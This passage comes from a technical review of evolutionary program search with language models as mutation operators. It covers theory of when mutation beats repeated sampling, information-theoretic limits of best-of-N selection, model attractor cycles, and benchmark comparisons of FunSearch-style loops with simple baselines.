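| α | Best expected score with budget n |
|---|---|
| positive | approximately √(2 ln n) / α |
| zero | proportional to n |
| negative | exponential in n |

If μ = 0.9, σ_M = 0.2 and recombination is no better than mutation, then α = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. With a budget of a million requests of equal cost, the formula gives about 5.3 for repeated sampling, where α is 1, and about 10.5 for the best search with mutation. These figures are approximations for large budgets, but they show the scale of the difference.

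Mutation helps here even though the average child is worse than its parent. Children of a parent that scores 5 average 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. One child in 161 matches or beats the parent, while only one fresh draft in 3.5 million scores 5 or more. But the average drop from parent to child grows with the parent's score. Children of a parent that scores 10 average 9, and only one in 3.5 million scores 10 or more, so the search becomes very slow at about that level.

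Repeated sampling would need about 10²⁴ drafts to match this doubled score, because its score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of drafts. In general, a positive α makes n requests in the loop worth about n^(1/α²) independent drafts, so even a constant-factor gain in score greatly extends what the search can reach in practice.

There may also be no gain. If σ_M is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the ratio (1 − μ)/σ_M is 2, and the minimum sets α to 1. Mutations then scatter too little to overcome the pull, so to a first approximation, the best search does no better than repeated sampling.

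If μ is exactly 1, the search can mutate the current candidate twice and keep the better child, which raises the score by an average of σ_M/√π per pair of mutations. With σ_M = 0.2, 1,000 mutations bring the score to about 56. The number of independent drafts needed to reach that score has almost 700 digits. If μ is above 1, the score grows by a constant percentage per mutation, and the search hardly needs selection.

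Brandenberger and colleagues associate a positive α with classical genetic algorithms, whose operators average or splice candidates at random, and the other two cases with operators that aim to improve a candidate, such as language models. The theorem proves what follows in each case, but not which case describes a particular generator. Scores in this model also have no upper limit, whereas the score for packing 26 circles has a maximum, and good programs tend to be harder to improve than bad ones. A real search could therefore begin with mutations that improve the average program and end with mutations that usually make it worse. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that a generator rewrites unusual programs into familiar forms, and it would do this to good programs too.

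### What the rest of the population is for

When each candidate is a single number, the search only needs to remember the best one. Brandenberger and colleagues use another problem to prove that a search can also need many different candidates. The answer is a hidden string x of n bits. Each generated candidate is a true equation that gives the sum, modulo 2, of a randomly chosen set of bits in x. Recombining two equations adds them together, which yields another true equation. An equation scores 1 if the bits it includes are exactly the bits that equal 1 in x, and 0 otherwise.

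If a search can store at most w candidates at a time, the number of requests it needs grows in proportion to

w + 2^(n−w)

Each independent equation in the pool halves the number of strings that x could be. With w of them, 2^(n−w) possibilities remain, and the search has to find the right one by guessing. Leaving aside constant factors, this gives for n = 40:

| Pool size w | Requests needed |
|---|---|
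| 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 million |
| 10 | 1 billion |

The pool's usefulness depends on how many independent candidates it holds, since a thousand copies of the same equation are worth no more than one. An evolutionary search whose population has filled up with variants of one program has few independent candidates, however many programs it stores. Replacing the pool with a compact set of notes doesn't help either, because a search whose memory is smaller than a certain multiple of n² bits almost certainly fails, even after exponentially many requests.

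All the stored equations score zero, so this search succeeds without partial credit. It can do so because the generator supplies true statements about the answer and recombination puts them together without error. Language models aren't guaranteed to do either. The theorem shows that a search can need diversity, but not that mathematical or engineering problems have this structure.

Brandenberger and colleagues also construct a problem that requires all three operations. The candidates are points in a square. Generation nearly always returns the bottom left corner and occasionally the bottom right one. Recombination returns a point on the bottom edge halfway between its parents, and mutation moves a point slightly upwards. The score peaks halfway up the square, extremely close to the left edge. To reach the peak, the search has to generate until it gets the bottom right corner, recombine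 repeatedly to keep halving the distance to the left edge, and then mutate to move up. Any policy that reaches 90 per cent of the best achievable score has to make substantial use of all three operations at least half the time.

Repeated sampling can't solve this problem however many samples are drawn, because generation only returns the two corners and never the peak. A language model with full support would give the peak a nonzero probability. FunSearch also separates the operations less neatly, because a prompt with two earlier programs lets the generator modify one, merge both or write something unrelated.

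### Where the information comes from

Apart from special cases like the hidden equations, a search with a frozen generator learns about the problem from the evaluator. The amount it has to learn can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out something with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so the one-in-100,000 solution takes 16.6 bits, or 3.3 for each of its five parts.

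There is a limit to how much of this best-of-N can supply. The usual measure of how far a new distribution q is from the original p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) ), summed over all outputs y

It is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under q than under p. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. If q is the distribution of the best of N drafts, then

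D(q ‖ p) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved this bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Earlier papers had used the expression on the right as the exact value, but they disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. For this model, the distribution of the best of N drafts can't be further from the original than ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the expression grows without limit as N increases. The expression is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N drafts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different method.

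Picking the best of 1,000 drafts can shift the model's output distribution by at most 8.5 bits, and picking the best of a million can shift it by at most 18.5. Each additional bit requires roughly twice as many drafts, and reaching the one-in-a-billion solution requires a shift of 29.9 bits.

If the loop selects the best of ten edits in each of five rounds, the bound is 2.0 bits per round, or about 10 bits in total. The best of 50 independent drafts is limited to 4.2 bits. These figures measure distance from different starting points, a series of edits without selection for the loop and the distribution of fresh drafts for repeated sampling. They are also upper limits and don't guarantee that the selected programs lead to better ones. Still, the loop's limit grows with the number of rounds, while the limit for repeated sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafts.

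Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to a related method that generates text in blocks and keeps the best of several continuations at each step. They note that this method generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples.

One can also measure how much information each evaluation provides. Doerr explains that an evaluation yields at most log₂ k bits if the score has k possible values. The five-part example has six possible scores, so the limit is 2.6 bits. The actual yield is lower because the result is often predictable. If one draft in 100,000 passes a test, each test yields only 0.00018 bits on average, because the draft will almost certainly fail. Over 100,000 drafts, this adds up to 18 bits. If one edit in ten succeeds, each test yields 0.47 bits on average, or 23 bits over 50 edits. Both searches gather roughly the same amount of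 information in total, but the loop gets about 2,600 times as much from each evaluation.

Most of the information in the final program comes from the generator. Specifying one particular 300-token text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes almost 5,000 bits. The evaluator has to contribute only 16.6 of them because the generator can already write working code and many different texts would solve the problem. A better generator can therefore reduce the need for a loop. If a newer model gets each part right with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, one fresh draft in 32 is complete on average, and repeated sampling is good enough.

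Population genetics has a similar account of natural selection. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes selection as taking information from the environment and coding it into DNA. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) discusses Motoo Kimura's measure, which assigns log₂(1/p) bits when a type with starting frequency p takes over a population. The paper objects that selection between only two possible types can't create more than one bit, however rare the winner was at the start. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a general limit on how much information can accumulate per generation. They found that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many places in the genome. The resemblance to a loop that collects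 many small improvements is suggestive, but DNA mutations, unlike a language model's proposals, aren't guided by knowledge learned in training.

### Scores that don't lead to the solution

The five-part example assumes that a program with a higher score is a better starting point. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse a stronger kind of feedback: a check on whether a partial text can still be completed correctly. Suppose the only correct text is a string of D zeros, and the generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability. On average, the search takes 2^D · D calls to the generator if the check applies only to complete strings, and 2D calls if it applies after every digit. For 20 digits, these averages are about 21 million calls and 40 calls.

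They also prove that a better algorithm can't always make up for missing feedback. In another of their problems, the generator picks each of the first D − 1 digits as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only one hidden sequence of those digits has a correct ending. Without a check on partial strings, every algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average in the worst case.

An ordinary evaluator measures how well a program works now, not whether it can become an excellent one. A circle packing can score well but leave no room for improvement, while a poor packing may need only a few more steps of optimisation. A check that tries to predict a program's potential can also be wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) deals with learned checks whose errors can grow as generation proceeds. It obtains guarantees despite these errors by backtracking, which means erasing some of the text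 and trying again. The loop's database similarly lets the system return to an older program when the descendants of the current best one stop improving.

Some evidence on real scores comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*. They ran an evolutionary system on six tasks with six language models and recorded which programs came from which parents, with up to 2,000 candidates per run. They found many local optima, programs that score better than everything the search can easily reach from them. The tasks differed greatly in how much partial credit they offered:

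- In most of the tasks that asked for a rule of thumb for packing or routing, about 80 per cent of the programs had results in the best fifth of the range.
- In a task that involved driving a car up a mountain, most programs did badly, a few did very well, and there was almost nothing in between.
- In a task that involved finding a formula for bacterial growth, 98 per cent of the programs were far from the best result, and small changes to a formula often altered its performance sharply.

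So the loop's gradual route is plausible for the rules of thumb but doubtful for the car. However, the models were from the generation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Liu and colleagues count two programs as neighbours if a model wrote one from the other, so a newer model can connect programs that an older one couldn't.

Whether edits preserve earlier gains also depends on the model. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on eight tasks under the same evolutionary procedure. The best runs made frequent small improvements and concentrated on similar solutions over time. The weaker ones drifted between dissimilar solutions, with occasional jumps and long periods without progress. How often a model improved on the best score so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its performance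 without evolutionary search. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run that improves more often will almost inevitably end up higher. Two other findings are stronger evidence. Models with nearly the same initial ability sometimes finished far apart, and mixing models to change how they refined solutions shifted the results as predicted.

Local optima can make the loop worse than repeated sampling. Suppose the five-part problem has a second design that scores as well as a program with four correct parts but can't lead to the solution. A loop that keeps only its best program may get stuck on this design forever, while repeated sampling still succeeds after an average of 100,000 drafts.

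Restarting solves the problem if enough runs avoid the trap. If nine out of ten runs get stuck and the loop restarts after every 100 edits, it needs about 1,000 edits. More generally, Doerr shows that if a search has a fixed chance of succeeding within s evaluations, restarts bring the expected number of evaluations down to a constant multiple of s. This is one reason FunSearch keeps separate islands and resets the weaker half. But if only one run in 10,000 avoids the trap, the loop needs about a million edits, ten times the number of independent drafts that repeated sampling would need.

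The right number of restarts depends on the chance of avoiding such traps, which is rarely known in advance. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs varies with the task, the search strategy and the size of the budget.

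## How the model's habits narrow its own mutations

The calculations so far have assumed that each mutation has a fixed chance of making progress. But a generator may keep proposing the same few programs, so that most requests add nothing to the population. The support stays the same, but the practical reach shrinks because the loop is unlikely to find the kinds of program that its mutations almost never produce. Brandenberger and colleagues' theorem gives the penalty when mutations pull good candidates back towards the average, but only experiments can show how language models behave when they mutate programs repeatedly.

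### 300 mutations without selection

In an ordinary run, programs can become alike because the evaluator scores one kind higher or because the generator keeps writing it. To isolate the generator's effect, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky removed selection in *Mutation Without Variation*. They asked a language model for one changed version of a program, then used that version as the next parent regardless of quality. Ordinary code checked only that each version was valid. Each chain continued for 300 accepted mutations.

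The programs steer an agent around a grid, in a small language with three control-flow commands, three logical operators, four tests, three directions and four actions. A short program in this language is

`IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)`

The agent turns left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves forward. Replacing each test, direction and action with the name of its category gives the program's skeleton:

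`IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`

If a mutation changes `TURN_LEFT` to `TURN_RIGHT`, the program is new but the skeleton is the same. If the next mutation changes it back, the chain has cycled between two programs without changing its skeleton. This skeleton covers 180 programs, not counting those that never act. Putting the whole program inside a `WHILE` loop creates a new skeleton. An attractor is a small set of programs or skeletons that chains tend to enter and rarely leave.

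The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, combining 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs of different sizes. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so over 93 per cent of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure already visited. The median chain had about ten skeletons.

For comparison, the researchers ran 150 chains with the random mutation of classical genetic programming. These chains averaged about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons, so the language allows far more variety than the model produced. Only one of the model's 150 chains contained more skeletons than the classical average.

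The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the wordings 30 times each from the medium-sized program, with these averages per chain:

| Instruction | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Produce a program that has been slightly restructured | 44 | 16 |
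| Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Generate a program with a small mutation applied | 52 | 1.7 |

Asking for small changes leads to small changes, as expected, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. Five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes each yielded only four programs from the smallest starting program, while the request for minor but meaningful modifications yielded 41. From the largest starting program, the same five instructions each yielded 155 to 241 programs, but at most seven skeletons. A large program has many parts to swap, so a chain can keep producing new programs without changing how they are built.

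In most chains, most of the variety appeared in the first 50 to 100 mutations. One chain then alternated between two programs for most of its remaining steps. Others stayed among similar programs for dozens of mutations, jumped to a very different program, and got stuck again there.

Models also fall into cycles when they rewrite ordinary prose. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier. The models also became more certain of their next version, and the previous version became easier to predict from the current one. Wang and colleagues link the cycles to the fact that a second paraphrase can undo the first, and they found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth. Reversibility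 may also explain the cycles in programs, because if `TURN_RIGHT` is a natural replacement for `TURN_LEFT`, the reverse is probably natural too.

### What carries over to a real search

The chains had no selection, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps its good programs in a database. A mutation that falls back into a familiar form therefore can't erase earlier progress, but it wastes a request if the search needs a new structure. If only 7 per cent of mutations led to new structures throughout a run, a FunSearch run with a million samples would still include 70,000 such mutations, while a search with 150 candidates would include about ten.

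Selection might also help the generator escape its attractors by supplying parents it wouldn't have written unprompted. Gurkan and colleagues leave this open and cite *Digital Red Queen*, a study in which language models evolved programs that fight each other. With selection, the programs became alike in behaviour but not in code.

In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin started from strong solutions to ten programming contests and ran 50 generations on each. Scores rose by about 2.3 per cent on average, but the programs stayed close to the original algorithms. They see a risk that the search overfits to its starting point, although small changes are also a sensible way to improve an already strong program.

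The tiny language is another limit. Python offers many more ways to write a program, and models have seen far more of it in training. This gives them more to draw on, but perhaps also stronger preferences for standard solutions. Gurkan and colleagues mention an experiment by Peitek, Hess and Apel in which a model repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. After some initial restructuring, successive versions became more similar, and some alternated between a few variants. This is weak evidence about AlphaEvolve, since code that is already readable needs little further change.

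The choice of model may matter most. Gurkan and colleagues tested seven models with the four instructions from the table. With Claude Sonnet 4, a chain contained as few as six different programs, all with the same skeleton. With GPT-5 Mini in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before answering, a chain contained up to 301 different programs, so every mutation was new, and up to 225 skeletons. This is well above the classical average. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also explored more with reasoning switched on. Narrow mutation therefore depends on the model and its settings, and a search with a strong reasoning model may suffer much less from it.

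However, each model had only one chain per instruction, and a single chain can be far from the average. In the main experiment, the chain with the exploratory instruction and the medium-sized program reached 162 programs, while 30 repeats of this setting averaged 269. The gap between the highest and lowest models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the models in between is uncertain.

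Finally, the study measured structure, not behaviour. Swapping left for right in the example leaves the skeleton unchanged but makes the agent move differently. In an AlphaEvolve program, the equivalent might be a new learning rate or a longer time limit, which can raise the score considerably. The skeleton count therefore understates useful variation when a program mainly needs tuning, and is a better guide when progress requires a different algorithm.

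### When novelty helps

One might conclude that the best generators are those that produce the most novel candidates. The comparison of 15 models by Zhang and colleagues, this time with selection, doesn't support this. It covered four kinds of task, with two versions of each:

- finding a short route through 30 or 60 cities
- writing prompts for summarising or simplifying text
- finding an equation that fits the motion of an oscillator
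- writing a rule for packing items into bins

For each task, every model started from the same population. Each search ran for 30 generations of ten candidates and drew parents from the top fifth of the population, favouring those with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues ran each model twice on each task and report over 72,000 calls in total, although their appendix gives five candidates per generation, not ten, for the prompt tasks.

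They defined the novelty of a candidate a as its distance from the most similar earlier one:

novelty(a) = min D(a, b), over all earlier candidates b

The distance D depends on the task. For routes, it is the share of connections between cities that two routes don't have in common. If a route through 60 cities shares 54 of its 60 connections with the closest earlier route, its novelty is 0.1 before rescaling. For prompts, D compares embeddings. For equations and packing rules, it compares outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so it measures the change in behaviour that skeletons leave out.

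Average novelty explained about 0.1 per cent of the variation in final scores, while the models' ability without evolutionary search explained about 10 per cent. Good optimisers more often produced candidates that beat the parents in their prompts, a frequency Zhang and colleagues call the local refinement rate. Large edits were associated with worse final results, but this association almost disappeared once the analysis included the refinement rate. Large edits therefore seem to lead to worse results because they improve on their parents less often.

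More novel candidates made a new record more likely in generations where the candidates were close together, but this benefit faded where they were already scattered. On the 60-city task, Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually concentrated on one region of good routes, while Mistral 7B kept producing very different routes and gained little from them.

Of the 15 models, GPT-4o had the highest average score without evolutionary search, but Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had the highest after it. On a common scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's average rose from 53 to 77, and the Mistral model's rose from 43 to 82.

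These results are consistent with those from the mutation chains if we distinguish two kinds of convergence. A search with scores can converge on a region because its candidates score well, whereas a chain without scores converges only because of the generator's biases. Both can lead to the same program, for instance when a standard optimisation method is both the most familiar program and the best one. When they lead to different programs, the generator keeps steering the search away from the better one.

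The study of 15 models also provides little evidence about searches that have to leave a good region to find a better one. Each run had at most 300 candidates, and frequent small improvements, such as swapping a few cities in a route, work well on many of the tasks. Setting a record in mathematics may instead require a change of method after thousands of candidates, once small improvements have run out.

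### Ways to keep mutations varied

Sampling at a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. Gurkan and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 throughout, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so low-temperature sampling can't explain their cycles. In the paraphrasing experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the temperature and got more variation between versions, but the two-step cycle remained, and raising the temperature further produced nonsense.

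Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature between 0 and 1.3 for two models. On the route tasks, the temperatures that produced more improvements over the parents also gave better final results. For the equations, the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant. It is therefore better to choose a temperature by how many mutations improve on their parents than by how different the mutations look.

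Wang and colleagues also tried changing 5 per cent of the text themselves after each round. They measured the strength of the cycle on a scale where 1 means every version is identical to the one two rounds before. Replacing words with synonyms lowered this value only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping the positions of words lowered it to 0.62, so changes to structure disrupted the cycle more than changes to vocabulary. A similar step for programs would be an occasional classical random mutation, which neither study tested.

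Different models may share some habits even if they differ in others. When Wang and colleagues alternated between four models, the paraphrases still fell into a two-step cycle. The other models' paraphrases also became increasingly predictable to one of the four, Llama 3 8B, as the rounds went on.

In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange and colleagues compared three arrangements for evolving programs on a circle-packing task: a single model, a fixed mix of models, and a mix that adapts to which models have produced improvements. The adaptive mix did best, but how much it gained over the fixed mix is unclear, because they call the difference significant in the text and slight in the graph's caption. The single model was GPT-5-nano, a small model, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from that of access to better models.

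*MadEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for evolving cosmological algorithms, also reports that choosing models adaptively worked better than using fixed weights. It attributes this to light models often being good enough early on, while code that is already optimised benefits from more capable ones. That is a reason to match the model to the stage of the search, whether or not mixing models makes the programs more diverse. Mixing can also make results worse. When Zhang and colleagues had some of the candidates written by a model that rarely improved on the parent programs, results on the route and bin-packing tasks fell steadily as that model's share grew.

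**Novelty rejection.** ShinkaEvolve's filter against near-copies checks each mutation against the whole island, so it can catch one that goes back to a grandparent, which a comparison with the parent alone would miss. In the circle-packing test, Lange and colleagues found that filtering by embeddings improved results substantially over no filter, and that adding a language model as a judge helped only marginally. This is the most direct evidence for any of these measures, though it comes from one task.

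The islands in FunSearch and ShinkaEvolve are separate populations, but they all draw on the same generator or mix of generators. If the generator strongly favours one kind of program, every island may end up with that kind. Gurkan and colleagues point to an analysis of LLaMEA, a system that evolves optimisation algorithms, in which independent runs tended to arrive at structurally similar programs. *ShinkaEvolve* doesn't test a version without islands, so its results don't show how much the islands contribute.

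**Explicit concepts.** Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, keep track of ideas instead of code. After each new program, a language model lists the concepts it uses and places them in a tree, with specific concepts below general ones. The system divides the programs into good and bad ones at a score threshold and gives each program b the weight

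w(b) = p(concepts of b | good) / p(concepts of b | bad)

The system then chooses parents in proportion to this weight. Suppose 60 per cent of the good programs and 20 per cent of the bad ones use constrained optimisation, while 10 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones place circles at random. If these are the only two concepts and the model treats them as independent, a program that uses constrained optimisation but not random placement has a weight of (0.6/0.2) · (0.9/0.6) = 4.5. A program that uses random placement but not constrained optimisation has a weight of (0.4/0.8) · (0.1/0.4) = 0.125. The system therefore chooses the first program 36 times as often as the second, even if they have the same score.

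The system also picks a concept and tells the generator to try to include it. Most picks favour concepts that are common in good programs, but about one in 20 favours concepts the system has rarely tried, which could push the generator into parts of the program space it would otherwise neglect.

Leleu and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.0 Flash on circle packing and other geometric and combinatorial problems, with 60 runs of 25 iterations per problem. Its average scores were higher than those from choosing parents at random, always choosing the best program, or choosing among the best five. But all four versions told the model to include a concept, so the experiment tested only the choice of parents. It also didn't compare how varied the resulting programs were.

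The gain came largely from fewer bad runs. Successful and unsuccessful runs identified much the same useful concepts, but the successful ones learned far more about which concepts to avoid. The method's measured advantage seems to come from steering the search away from the generator's unhelpful habits. The experiment does not show whether the method also leads to ideas that the generator would rarely propose.

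## Experiments that compare the loop with repeated sampling

Researchers can test whether a search finds more than the generator would realistically produce on its own by running the same generator with the same budget in the loop and on independent drafts, then comparing the best results. Unlike independent drafting, the loop gives the generator earlier candidates and selects among them by score, and most systems also maintain a population with islands, archives and rules for choosing parents. An experiment that adds all of these at once can show that the loop helps, but not which part of it is responsible.

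Two simple methods help separate the effects of the loop's parts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) proposes sequential conditioned sampling, which draws a batch of programs, puts a few randomly chosen ones into the prompt for the next batch, and picks the best program only at the end. Beck and colleagues propose Hill Sampling, which always prompts the model to edit the best program so far and keeps no others.

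| Method | Generator sees earlier candidates | System selects by score | System maintains a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | no | only at the end | no |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | yes, a random few | only at the end | only the previous batch |
| Hill Sampling | yes, the best one | every round | no |
| FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve | yes | every round | yes |

### The first ablations

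The original papers tested the loop mainly by removing parts of it. FunSearch compared prompts containing one earlier program with prompts containing two. Both versions use the loop, so the comparison doesn't show how well independently sampled programs would have done.

Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve without evolution on matrix multiplication and on kissing numbers. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. This version gave the generator the same initial program in every request, and it did worse than the full system on both tasks. The test removes all parts of the evolutionary loop together, since the generator no longer receives its own earlier output and the system has nothing to select or store.

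Rui Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design with Large Language Models*. They compared four evolutionary methods on four problems, with nine models and five runs per setting, and concluded that evolutionary search matters. But their models date from 2024 or earlier, and the loop may help a better model less.

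### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 in model fees per problem. Each problem asks for an object, such as a set of points or a step function, that makes a certain number as large or as small as possible. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so they used ShinkaEvolve to represent the elaborate systems. They gave all methods the same short prompts, because expert hints alone can determine the result of such a comparison.

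The independent drafts came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sequential conditioned sampling used the same model in batches of 20. From the second batch on, each prompt included three random programs from the previous batch that had run without errors, with their scores. After ten batches, the method restarted from scratch.

| Problem | Goal | Independent drafts | Sequential conditioned sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
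|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | low | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | high | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | low | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | low | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | high | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | low | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
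| Heilbronn triangles | high | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | high | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | high | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

ShinkaEvolve, independent drafts and sequential conditioned sampling all tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent drafts on five and lost on two, and it beat sequential conditioned sampling on three and lost on four. ShinkaEvolve therefore has some advantage over independent drafts but no visible advantage over sequential conditioned sampling, which is a simpler loop.

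In sequential conditioned sampling, later drafts depend on earlier ones, so it does not test the bare generator. It beat independent drafts on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. The system doesn't select programs by score along the way, but the prompt includes three programs with their scores, so the generator can build on the best one.

ShinkaEvolve and the baselines had equal budgets, but ShinkaEvolve spread its requests over Gemini 2.5 Pro and two cheaper Gemini models, while the baselines used only Pro. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. When they repeated ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing search with the minimal prompt, it reached its usual best value in only one of three runs. Any single row of the table is therefore weak evidence. They did adjust ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour,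 because it wasn't competitive with the defaults.

OpenEvolve, run with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini instead of the Gemini models, completed only six of the nine problems and mostly did worse than the other methods. For circle packing it reached 2.541, no better than the plain grid.

The kissing number problem is an exception, because all three cheap methods ended between 402 and 438, while AlphaEvolve found 593, one more than the 592 mathematicians had already reached. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often write the sphere positions down directly instead of extending a known construction, and they expected iteration to help with such problems. Yet sequential conditioned sampling reached 438, the same as independent drafts. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the gap could come from the budget, the expert knowledge or the loop.

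Gideoni and colleagues think their results probably hold for much larger budgets too. The kissing number problem is a reason for doubt, because every method ended far below the record, and a tie at $20 gives little indication of which one would reach it with $20,000.

### Competitions with limited time or few programs

The same study included ten machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from contests on the website Kaggle. The baseline was AIDE, a system designed for such competitions. Each method used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 24 hours on the same hardware.

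Here, seeing earlier candidates made a clear difference. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE in six competitions, while independent drafts did so in only two. AIDE and sequential conditioned sampling each beat the median human entry in eight competitions, and independent drafts did so in four. Even the independent drafts involved some feedback, because first attempts almost never ran without errors and Gideoni and colleagues let both baselines debug each program until it worked.

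Independent drafts did much better on ALE-Bench LITE, a set of ten hard optimisation tasks such as scheduling and routing. Each method wrote 50 programs per task, and each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least eight of ten tasks about one time in 18, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Both comparisons also used the same ShinkaEvolve programs, so one unlucky set of searches would have made both baselines look better.

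Gideoni and colleagues offer two explanations. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits parts of a program instead of rewriting it, and this may slow progress when there are only 50 attempts. It also builds programs strictly one after another, so an early program can lead the whole search toward poor solutions. Both explanations fit the theory of local optima, and both problems should matter less in a longer search with several islands.

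### Keeping only the best program

Beck and colleagues tested selection by score more cleanly. In each round, Hill Sampling draws 64 or 512 edits to the current best program from a frozen generator and replaces that program if an edit scores at least as high. Their repeated-sampling baseline always draws edits to the original program. Both prompts contain one program, so the same number of responses should use roughly the same number of tokens unless the best program becomes much longer.

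Each method had three runs per task and the same total number of responses. The tasks used different open models:

- packing 26 circles, with gpt-oss-20b and 12,800 responses per run
- sums and differences of sets, with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and 38,400 responses
- Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct and 5,120 responses

On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. In a separate run that allowed more time for each program, Hill Sampling used a model with only 20 billion parameters and scored 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It reached that score after 14 rounds of 512 edits, in under five hours on eight GPUs.

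Hill Sampling with 512 edits per round did best on the minimum-overlap problem. Repeated sampling had a high average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best run. With only three runs, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

On sums and differences of sets, the methods didn't differ significantly, and the best run of each scored about 1.1095. In experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve also stopped at 1.1095, while independent drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1.1237. The lower score looks like a local optimum where very different searches get stuck. In Beck and colleagues' experiments, the starting program probably contributed, because it considers only integers below 250 and the best known sets contain much larger ones. A draft written from the task description doesn't inherit that restriction, which is one way repeated sampling can beat a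 loop.

Beck and colleagues then tested whether adding common components of evolutionary search would improve Hill Sampling. They spread edits over several high-scoring programs, added random or dissimilar programs to that group, and showed several good programs in one prompt. They also ran 64 separate subpopulations, gave the generator a history of its attempts and their scores, and included each program's output in the next prompt. All of these additions made the results worse than those of plain Hill Sampling.

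They tested these additions only on the minimum-overlap problem, which they chose because it needs the fewest rounds of improvement. A run in the main comparison had ten rounds of 512 edits. Islands and archives have little chance to help in a search this short. Each task also had its own model, so some of the differences between tasks may come from the models.

### What 40 runs show that one run hides

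Results from one or three runs can give the wrong ranking, as Oved and colleagues show in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and gpt-5-mini as the generator. The systems were OpenEvolve, EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting programs, and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search to recent progress. Two of the tasks were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. The other three came from computer engineering:

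- PRISM, in which a program schedules work for servers that run language models
- Cloudcast, in which it plans how to broadcast data at low cost
- transaction scheduling, in which it orders transactions so that they finish quickly

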